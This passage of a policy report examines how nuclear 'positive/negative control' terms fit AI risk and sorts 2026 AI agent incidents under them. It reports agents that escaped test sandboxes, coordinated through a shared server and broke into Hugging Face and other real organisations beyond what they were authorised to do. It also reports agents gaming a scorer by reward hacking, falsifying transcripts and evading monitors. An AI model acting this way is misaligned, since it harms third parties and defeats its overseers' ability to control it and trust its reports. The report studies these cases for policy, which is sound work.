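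Established industries don't offer a ready-made distinction either, because they use "loss of control" for both faults and the actions of outsiders. Stix and colleagues found that the term can mean a skid in the car industry, a departure from the flight path in aviation, and unauthorized access to personal data in cybersecurity. In the nuclear industry, it can refer to a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. Defence documents use it, among other things, for an adversary gaining control of a nuclear weapon, which is close to what AI researchers would call misuse. Stix and colleagues conclude that none of these industries has yet properly accounted for a system that might itself drive the loss of control. A term borrowed from any of them would probably need the same addition as negative control.

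### Control handed over with permission

Some losses of control might involve no unauthorized act by anyone. Chin and colleagues describe how Klarna, a payments company, gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant. The assistant reportedly handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 people. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while humans averaged eleven. Klarna sharply reduced its hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again.

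Klarna's managers had the authority to make these decisions, and nothing in the account suggests that the assistant disobeyed them. The company could change course, so this was at most a partial and temporary loss of control. But suppose that most companies, government offices and armies made similar decisions over twenty years, each for a sensible reason, and that the people who used to do the work retired. Their successors might be unable to run the economy or the state without the AI systems, or even to adequately understand how the systems ran them.

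Kulveit and others named this danger "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. As Chin and colleagues summarize it, incentives within the economy, culture and the state could cause each to drift away from what people want. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Proposed remedies include measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much, and strengthening the influence people still have.

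The four-outcome grid doesn't help with this danger. At every step, someone entitled to hand over a task does so, and the AI system does only that task, so both kinds of control hold. Adding the source of the act to the grid doesn't help either, because there is no unauthorized act.

Calling the handovers illegitimate may not save the nuclear terms. Each company may have had the right to automate its own offices, but nobody had the right to hand over the whole economy, and nobody asked the public. Yet nobody could have authorized that handover either, because, as Chin and colleagues note, humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority. Negative control requires a legitimate authority that did not give the order, and here such an authority may never have existed.

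A better answer is that positive control fails at the end. If a government ordered its ministries to take a function back from AI and they couldn't, a legitimate order would go unfulfilled. But this failure would appear only when somebody gave the order, perhaps years after it had become impossible to carry out. It might never appear if officials didn't try because they knew the attempt would be ruinous.

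There is some evidence that people can lose the ability to take back work they have given to AI. Chin and colleagues cite three randomized trials in which people worked with an AI assistant that the researchers then removed without warning. On a test of fractions, these people solved 57 percent of the problems, compared with 73 percent for those who had never had the assistant. This is a short-term effect on individuals, which falls far short of showing that a society would be disempowered. People have also let calculators, matches and other tools replace many skills with no great loss.

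Researchers disagree about whether gradual disempowerment should count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues leave it out because it is too uncertain for their method, although they acknowledge that loss of control may happen so gradually that nobody can say when it occurred. Gradual disempowerment easily fits the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, since people would no longer be able to set goals and achieve them. STAMP can include it too, but only if somebody has set a safety constraint that the handovers break, such as a minimum number of trained staff. Barrett and colleagues list missing constraints as a separate cause of lost control, and suggest that regulators may fail to set them because AI develops faster than regulation.

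Chin and colleagues recommend that organizations hand over work to AI in small, reversible steps and keep a fallback in case they have to withdraw the AI. An organization could test its fallback by ordering a department to work without AI for a week. If the department couldn't manage, the organization would discover a failure of positive control while it could still hire and train people to correct it.

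## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 sort under the two terms

In the summer of 2026, several organizations disclosed that AI agents under their control had done things nobody had asked for. Four questions help sort these cases: what people had authorized, what the agent did, who or what was the source of the act, and whether anyone intended the harm. These questions were fairly easy to answer for GTG-1002, the 2025 spying operation, because people had picked the victims and wanted the stolen data, but in most of the 2026 incidents no person picked the victims.

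### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of the 898 tasks, an agent had to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a "flag", data proving that it had got in. The agents worked in an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, to measure the models' full ability.

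About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used a shared internal server to exchange notes, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials for them and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

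OpenAI had authorized each agent to attack one target through one specified flaw. Only Hugging Face could have authorized an attack on its own systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the instructions clearly limited the method agents could use. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models.

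The agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts, show that the agents had recognized the limit. One reads, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. These notes are hard to reconcile with Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

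The break-in was therefore a failure of negative control, unless authorization to pass a test covers every way of passing it. It also does not fit neatly under either the US Energy Department's use-control rules, which mainly address malevolent acts, or its safety rules, which cover slips and errors, because the agents acted deliberately but showed no malice. The closest nuclear case is an officer who fires without asking permission because he thinks it will help his side.

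### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that most were mainly interested in the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The notes for 97 of them mentioned the scorer, and the notes for 89 mentioned solutions or records of other test runs. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

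Many agents had little use for solutions because, within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the right flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find clues about how the check worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have passed by handing in the flag.

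The finding on motive is good evidence that "they stole the answers" is too simple an explanation, but the percentages are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the classification, and some of the attacking agents ran on that model. The investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a record of somebody else's test run might contain both a solution and a clue about the scorer. A model's notes also may not fully explain its actions.

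On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score, which supports the view that they pursued an assigned task too hard. The difficulty of the tasks mattered a great deal. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, some of which were probably impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended that. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board:

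(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Tasks that no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to come up there as tasks that at least one model had solved. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to take part.

But OpenAI had assigned the agents a flaw to exploit, and they instead pursued a score by any means. Researchers call this substitution reward hacking. OpenAI traces it to training, in which agents were sometimes rewarded for cheating or for probing systems they had no legitimate reason to probe, and so did more of it. When training encourages an aim that nobody intended, that aim counts as the system's own for the purpose of identifying the source of an act, even if the aim is only to pass a test.

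Some agents did things that didn't help their own scores. They shared discoveries that were only useful to others, and a few volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. When one hesitated to give up its remaining budget, another pressed it to go ahead because the result would save "hundreds". Of the 100 agents that joined at the peak, 21 gave helping their peers or strengthening the group as a reason. Agents that were only pursuing their own tasks too hard wouldn't have given up the chance to pass them. The sacrifice may have been small, though, because many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training models to work together through an official tool.

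Most plausibly, training had left these models with an aim of getting passing scores, for themselves and partly for other agents, and they acted on it when given impossible tasks. Unlike a human spy's loyalty, this aim seems to have depended heavily on circumstances. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software that customers' agents normally run with, and its tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than one percent of the earlier level. But Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so their findings don't rule it out.

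### What people at OpenAI got wrong

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents began leaving notes for one another in May, and late that month an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about another ExploitGym run. The staff on call traced the cause and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out the shared server, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

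These errors explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why the agents went to Hugging Face. The training that had rewarded some of this behaviour better explains that. People at OpenAI therefore unintentionally contributed to the agents' goal as well as their opportunity to pursue it.

Positive control is harder to judge. Nobody ordered the agents to stop during the attack, so strictly no legitimate order to stop went unfulfilled. But OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. A developer that doesn't know its agents are attacking a company can't give much assurance that it would stop them.

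### Pretend targets that turned out to be real

The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, where it found three incidents of a different kind. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and then broke into the systems of three real organizations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, explains that the tests were meant to take place in isolated, fictional settings. Someone had misconfigured the environment, which left the models a way to reach the internet.

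Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. That rate is a poor measure of how often Claude would attack a real company if it could, because most of the runs presumably gave it no way to reach one.

What people had authorized is less clear here than at OpenAI. Anthropic had permitted Claude to attack the organizations in the exercise, and Claude may at first have had no reason to think that a target was real. Its position was like that of a pilot sent to bomb a practice range that a clerk has mistakenly drawn around an inhabited village. The error is the clerk's if the pilot bombs the village unknowingly, but the pilot is partly at fault if he sees signs that people live there and bombs it anyway.

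Something like the washing did appear in these tests. Paganini reports that the three models involved, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype, each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. Misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the real systems, but because the same human mistake led to different behaviour in different models, what happened next also depended on the model.

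Published accounts of the case differ on this point. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, treats it as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The entry is AI-generated and isn't the official view of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Anthropic accepts more blame in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, writing that it doesn't believe the incidents were "operational issues alone". It admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and names explicit boundaries in the prompt among the layers it had needed. If a boundary exists only in the configuration, a misconfiguration can remove it, and the agent then has to infer what it may do.

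Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience when it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that they included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the activity came from Mythos 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the actions. One agent breached GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. As far as the published accounts show, the agents were working on their assigned tasks but went beyond them, since the institute had not asked for any of these acts. Creating a false identity takes several purposeful steps, so those attempts are unlikely to have been accidental.

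The access to an Australian Medicare portal in June is much harder to sort. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, mentions only that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database. The model might have used a password it had no right to, or it might have opened a page that its owners had left unprotected. Someone might have set it a task that seemed to require the data. Without the model's instructions and a record of what it did, nobody can tell whether it overreached or the request was badly worded.

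| Incident | What people had authorized | What the agents did | Likely source | Did a person intend harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | Attacks on test software by a specified route | Broke into an outside company | An aim that training had encouraged | No |
| **Anthropic's tests** | Attacks on fictional organizations | Broke into three real ones | A mistake in the set-up, then the models' own conduct | No |
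| **UK tests** | Hacking tasks within the institute's limits | Took 19 unsanctioned actions | Excessive pursuit of the task | No |
| **Medicare portal** | Unclear | Accessed a health database | Unclear | Unclear |
| **GTG-1002 (2025)** | Use of Claude within Anthropic's rules | Helped to spy on companies and governments | The people directing it | Yes |

Negative control failed in every row where the authorization is known, including the last. It failed both for the human spies and for the agents that nobody had directed, so the term alone doesn't distinguish the 2026 incidents from ordinary misuse.

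### Who answers for an agent

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote about the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK tests together in August, in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*. He thinks looking for what went on inside the agent misses the point. He finds "rogue" inaccurate because the agents were trying to complete tasks people had set. He doesn't much like "autonomous" either, since they were following instructions, although in ways their instructors plainly didn't want. He doesn't offer a better word, but he does offer a rule that someone owns each agent and answers for what it does.

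Martin takes the rule from Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. A commander who bombs a building believing it holds enemy fighters is responsible if it turns out to be full of civilians, and he is just as responsible if he sends in a swarm of robots instead. Martin adds that Western governments blamed Russia for the damage done by NotPetya, malicious software that spread to companies around the world in 2017, although nobody thought Russia had meant to hit all of them.

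The rule is sound, but it doesn't identify the source of the act. If a colonel fires without orders, the launch is unauthorized even if his general has to answer for it. Holding OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face attack gives its engineers a strong reason to find out whether to fix a server, withdraw impossible tasks or change how they train the model, but it doesn't show which of these is needed.

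Martin supports his rule by comparing the agents to small children who don't know right from wrong and don't understand what they are doing. The METR investigation, published a few weeks later, makes that comparison look doubtful, since agents had written that the attack was outside their permission. But the rule doesn't depend on the comparison, because a commander is responsible for soldiers who know better as well as for those who don't.

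It is harder to decide who the owner is. Martin holds the UK institute responsible for its tests, because it ran them, and the institute has accepted this. No one was watching the agents in real time, and it isn't clear that anyone could have stopped them, so the institute has promised monitoring and a way to intervene. But Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models, and the institute couldn't have trained the tendency out of them. A driver answers for speeding and the car's manufacturer for faulty brakes, and agents will probably require a similar division of responsibility.

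Courts may end up drawing that line. After the July break-in, Alabama's attorney general issued subpoenas to OpenAI under consumer-protection law, according to a column in the Indian magazine The Week. The columnist takes this as an early sign that judges won't accept "the model went rogue" as an excuse for much longer. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, so it doesn't show what a court would decide.

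Martin also argues that the incidents did negligible harm, perhaps none. That seems to understate the harm to Hugging Face, because the agents had copied its private code and obtained credentials for its live systems. But he makes a fair point that nobody was hurt and that the conditions were highly artificial.

### Permission for a machine

The organizations involved describe these incidents in terms of permission. Anthropic writes of "unauthorized access", and the UK institute writes of "unsanctioned" actions. OpenAI's technical report calls the break-in the first known case of an agent collective "acting offensively without authorization", and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "unauthorized channels".

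These phrases refer to permission from different people. "Unauthorized access" is an old computer security term for entering a system without its owner's permission. "Authorized scope", which OpenAI uses in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, means what the agent's user or developer has allowed it to do. An agent that deletes its user's files after being told only to read them has exceeded its scope without entering anyone else's system. At Hugging Face, the agents lacked both kinds of permission.

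OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". The phrase applies authorization to the model itself, whereas in nuclear practice only the missile crew has orders to stay within. Programs have long had permissions too, but a computer usually enforces them, so a program without permission to open a file can't open it. OpenAI expects Astra to respect limits that nothing enforces, as an employee would. It therefore treats the model's conduct as authorized or unauthorized, which suits an insider better than a weapon.

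The wording also shifts between what people permit and what they want. At the launch, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said the company had taught Astra to stay within what the user "intended", as quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The user's intention is a better guide than a literal instruction when the instruction leaves something out, but a worse one when the user intends something he has no right to do, such as reading a rival's email. An agent that stayed within that user's intentions would be committing misuse on his behalf. OpenAI deals with this danger separately, listing protections against harmful cyber actions "due to misuse or misalignment".

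In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because of problems with authorization. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization, or for how it told users what it had done. In tests, it sometimes went beyond its permitted task without checking back.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's name for stopping before a task is finished. Jain says it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is the always/never dilemma inside a single model. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle fails to carry out a legitimate order, while one that pushes through every obstacle takes actions nobody ordered. Nuclear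 planners could put "always" and "never" into separate parts of a weapon, but in a model the same training affects both.

OpenAI was meanwhile dealing with another breach, in which an agent in training had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. Negative control failed, because the agent acted without permission. The run did stop when people ordered it to, so they kept positive control at least over the ability to stop it.

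Inaccurate reporting, the other complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra, makes such episodes harder to sort. At Hugging Face, agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the agents' notes suggest that the agents meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators could establish this because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to. Investigators of a future incident may therefore have to infer the source of the act mainly from what the agent did.

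## What defence officials hear in these terms, and wordings that separate the two dangers

An official deciding whether to deploy an AI agent may hear only a sentence or two about its dangers. Defence officials already use "positive control" and "loss of control", often with other meanings. A sentence that distinguishes misuse from loss of control in writing may therefore fail to do so in a briefing.

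### Losing control to somebody

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required weapons to be robust enough that failures would rarely cause an unintended engagement or "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties".

The directive's phrase covers only cases where someone else has taken over the system, such as a drone hijacked by an enemy. In AI research, loss of control also includes a drone that stops obeying everyone. An official who learned the phrase from the directive could hear a warning about loss of control of AI and conclude that the answer was better cybersecurity.

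The 2012 text isn't consistent, however. The full phrase appears three times, and the shorter "loss of control of the system", which doesn't mention unauthorized parties, appears eight times. On its own, the shorter phrase could cover a weapon that escapes everyone's control. But the enclosure on testing uses it while referring back to the policy paragraph that has the full phrase, so it may be an abbreviation. When the Department of Defense amended the directive in May 2017, it kept "to unauthorized parties" in the policy section. Outside the department, CNAS (2021) published principles for military autonomy meant to reduce the probability of "loss of control of the system", again without mentioning a hostile party.

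The next full version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops "loss of control" and refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". This covers more hostile acts, since an enemy who feeds false signals to a drone's navigation has interfered with it even if he can't steer it. The new wording also avoids calling hostile interference "loss of control", a term AI researchers use for a different danger.

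An AI weapon that acted on its own goals would still come under the 2023 directive. If it used force against people or objects that its commanders or operators did not intend as targets, that would be an "unintended engagement", whatever the reason. It could also count as a "failure", which the directive defines as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as intended. The listed causes of failure include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, enemy cyberattacks, jamming and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. The list doesn't mention the system's own goals, but it is explicitly incomplete. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the department's ethical principles require the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

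An official who knows the directive might therefore classify an AI system's own goals as one more cause of failure, alongside coding errors and jamming. That classification at least means the danger gets considered, but it also suggests that engineers can fix it like a bug, when blocking one unwanted act would leave the goal in place.

The 2023 definition of failure also contains a version of the always/never dilemma. Under it, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, rather than getting the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

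The directive's limits on individual engagements are its most useful part for a briefer. A weapon must complete an engagement within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. These limits are similar to the authorized scope of an AI agent, so an officer will readily understand a warning that an agent may work outside its assigned area.

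The 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe in this rule. It also had a separate fail-safe rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets for themselves if they lost communications. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 version doesn't include that fail-safe rule.

The directive applies only to weapons and excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, even if the Pentagon had been running them. A briefer who mentions "autonomous systems" may lead officials to think of drones when the danger is an agent in an office network. Even for weapons, Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without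 further intervention *once activated*, which means somebody has already decided to switch it on.

### AI that respects the chain of command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

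To an AI researcher, this sounds like a requirement that the system itself obey its commanders and not pursue goals of its own. The rest of the memorandum suggests that Trump was at least as worried about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. With limited exceptions, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that people largely see the rule on contracts as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They add that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of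 AI.

These rules about suppliers concern positive control, although the memorandum doesn't use the term. The fear is that somebody outside the government will block a legitimate order from being carried out. An AI system could also leave an order unfulfilled by deliberately doing a task badly, but the clause names only companies and adversaries.

The memorandum deals with the system itself in separate requirements. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the definitions of these words are more precise than either nuclear term:

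- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including those for which nobody designed the system.
- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action.

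Reliability and robustness belong mainly to positive control. Steerability concerns the system's goals, which neither nuclear term refers to. Controllability is closest to what AI researchers fear losing, but it is weaker than negative control. An operator who watches an agent delete a database and then restores the records has monitored the agent and corrected the result, but the agent still did something nobody ordered. None of the four words refers specifically to an assurance that the system won't act without an order.

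The memorandum defines "chain of command" as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority is exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective". On this definition, a president who ordered an AI system to carry out a coup could not appeal to the chain of command, because his objective would be unlawful. The definition does not rule out a lawful but disastrous order.

The memorandum's definition of AI incident response is less helpful. It covers the response to degraded performance, lost data or "spillage" (data ending up where it shouldn't be). It also includes technical malfunctions and hostile attacks. But suppose a military AI agent finished its task quickly by breaking into a contractor's server. Its performance would not have degraded, and the military might have lost no data. An official who applied the definition literally might not recognize this as an AI incident.

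The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had not published a new directive by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Russian by RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"). No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

The Post also reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed several requirements from a draft of international rules on AI weapons, including predictable and reliable operation and human checks on targets chosen by AI. According to the newspaper, the deleted passages resemble the existing directive's requirements for human judgement and compliance with the laws of war. The deletions may suggest what the government would like to change, but they are weak evidence of what the rewritten directive will contain.

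In June, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the rewrite. He worried that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He described the existing rules as a way to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow people to stop them. He discussed these dangers clearly without using the terms "positive control" or "negative control".

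More officers will soon need this vocabulary. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target date of 1 October 2027 for the initial operation of a new command for drones and other unmanned systems.

### Other meanings of "positive" and "negative"

"Positive control" has so many established uses that a mixed audience of officials could easily hear several different things.

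| Listener's background | Familiar phrase | What it means there | Possible misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear custody** | Weapons "under positive control" | Authorized people hold the weapons and can account for them | The AI is safe because we know where it is |
| **Nuclear surety** | "Positive measures" | Deliberate safeguards, including those against unwanted use | Positive control is about preventing use |
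| **Strategic bombers** | Positive control procedure | Bombers turn back at a set point unless they receive an explicit order to continue | Positive control means that nothing happens without an order |
| **Air traffic** | Positive control of airspace | Controllers identify, track and direct aircraft electronically | Positive control means constant supervision |
| **Laboratory science** | Positive and negative controls | Test samples that should and should not produce a result | The terms describe an experiment |

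The bomber procedure is the most awkward case because it served both kinds of control. During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command used it to get bombers into the air, so that a Soviet attack could not destroy them on the ground, without committing them to attack. Taking off early helped ensure that the bombers could strike if ordered, which is positive control as this report uses the term. The crews also needed an explicit order to attack, which prevented an unordered strike and so provided negative control. Somebody who remembers the procedure could reasonably think that "positive control" means assurance against unwanted use.

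In air traffic control, the alternative to positive control is procedural control, under which pilots follow agreed routes, heights and times. An air force officer who hears that an agent is "not under positive control" may think it is following set rules without live supervision, not that it will fail to obey an order. A biologist at a public health agency may not have a military meaning in mind.

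Naval officers may instead think of command by negation, in which a subordinate commander can act on his own judgement within his assigned role, and his superior steps in only to stop or change the action. Silence can therefore count as permission, which makes it harder to apply a definition of negative control that depends on whether somebody gave an order.

American doctrine may be moving towards a similar arrangement for AI. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of targeting principles that the military approved in April 2026. The revision envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now. It also suggests that faster warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational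 decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement is compatible with the new passage, which is about future systems.

If an AI system starts an action while a person watches, the legitimate order has to be either an earlier approval of the mission or the watcher's silence. If silence is enough, everything the system does could count as authorized even when the watcher is asleep. A briefer should therefore specify which actions need a person's approval and which may proceed unless someone objects, because "we have negative control" doesn't make that clear.

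### Whether the nuclear comparison helps

One advantage of using the nuclear comparison in a briefing is that defence officials take both halves of the always/never dilemma seriously. A briefer can use this to explain why an AI agent isn't automatically better if it refuses more requests, or safe if it finishes every task.

But nuclear weapons also bring to mind a rare decision that very few people are allowed to make. Only a few governments own them, and the order to use them may never come. By contrast, many companies run AI agents, ordinary employees use them, and the agents act all day. Feaver and Geers expected the always/never dilemma to fit cyber conflict less well for a similar reason. An official who thinks of a launch may ask for a single approval at the start of a task, even though limits that apply throughout the task are needed more.

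Nuclear weapons also make people think of a very large disaster. This may help a briefer who wants officials to take AI seriously, but it could make smaller failures look irrelevant. Officials who expect something like an accidental launch may ignore an incident in which an agent reads one file outside its task. The incident does little harm, but the same behaviour could matter a great deal once the agent has more access.

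Doctrine can show what the words mean in documents, but not what officials understand when they hear them. An inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers could brief one group of officials in nuclear terms and give another group the same briefing in plain words. Both groups would then read short cases, such as a stolen password, a faulty script and an agent that breaks into another system to finish its work, and choose a safeguard for each. If the group that heard the nuclear terms chose passwords and staff screening for the agent more often than the plain-words group, the terms would have misled them, even if they could repeat the definitions correctly. The test should include officials from the air force, the navy and civilian agencies, since their existing vocabulary differs.

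### Wordings that name the source

Other classifications identify more directly who or what causes the harm. The AI Risk Repository, a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts risks partly by the entity that causes them, which may be a human, an AI system or something else, and by whether the harm is intentional. Harm counts as intentional if the outcome was expected in pursuit of a goal, so intentional harm needn't involve malice.

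In these categories, GTG-1002's spying counts as human and intentional. The attack on Hugging Face was most plausibly AI and intentional, since the agents knew they were attacking an outside company and did so in pursuit of a score. It can be hard to decide whether the entity is human or AI, though. GTG-1002's operators picked the victims, but Claude made many of the smaller decisions during the attacks.

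Researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI company, divide the risks of very capable AI into four groups:

- **Misuse** is harm that a user deliberately brings about with an AI system, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment** is harm that an AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes** are harms that an AI system causes without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks** arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

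Misuse and misalignment roughly match the two dangers that the nuclear terms are supposed to separate. The category of mistakes also distinguishes ordinary faults from a system's pursuit of its own goals, and gradual disempowerment could fall under structural risks. But misuse and misalignment both depend on what the developer intended. If the head of an AI company used its models to seize power, that would be misuse in the ordinary sense, but it would not go against the developer's intent. The line between misalignment and a mistake also depends on what the system "knew", which investigators may be unable to establish when its notes are missing or misleading.

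Legal texts tend to name an outcome instead of a cause. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, counts a model evading the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk. To qualify, the risk must be large enough to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law deals separately with unauthorized access to a model's weights, so it distinguishes an escaped model from a stolen one. The phrase "developer or user" is less clear when the two disagree. If a developer tries to stop an agent that is still obeying a criminal user, the agent may be evading the developer's control but not the user's.

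The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment and deception as possible causes and treats the use of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons as separate risks. People can lose control in this sense without anyone else taking it, which is almost the reverse of the Pentagon's 2012 phrase. But the wording doesn't specify which people have lost control. For example, if thieves steal a model from a company, its staff can't shut down the stolen copy, although the thieves can.

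Suppose that a defence ministry is considering an AI agent to repair its computer network. Security staff have found two problems. An intruder could give the agent instructions, and the agent sometimes enters systems outside its task because this helps it finish a repair. A briefer could describe the position in any of these ways:

| Wording | The briefing sentence | What it gains | What it loses |
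|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | "We can't yet assure negative control of the agent." | It is short and covers both problems | It doesn't distinguish them, and listeners may know other meanings |
| **Pentagon, 2012** | "We could lose control of the agent to unauthorized parties." | It clearly warns of an intruder | It omits what the agent does without an intruder |
| **Pentagon, 2023** | "Unauthorized parties could interfere with the agent, or it could fail and take unintended actions." | It covers both problems in language that officials already use | "Fail" sounds like a fault that an ordinary repair will fix |
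| **June 2026 memorandum** | "The agent may not respect the chain of command." | It emphasizes authority | Listeners may blame the supplier, and it doesn't say what the agent might do |
| **MIT** | "A human or the AI could intentionally cause harm." | It names both possible sources | "Intentionally" may sound like a claim that the agent is malicious or conscious |
| **DeepMind** | "The agent presents risks of misuse and misalignment." | It gives each problem its own name | Many officials will need an explanation of "misalignment" |
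| **SB 53** | "The agent could evade the control of its developer or user." | It warns that the agent itself may get away | It omits the intruder and exaggerates a repair that people can still stop |
| **EU Code** | "We could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the agent." | It specifies what people would be unable to do | It doesn't mention an intruder or the agent's habit of entering other systems |

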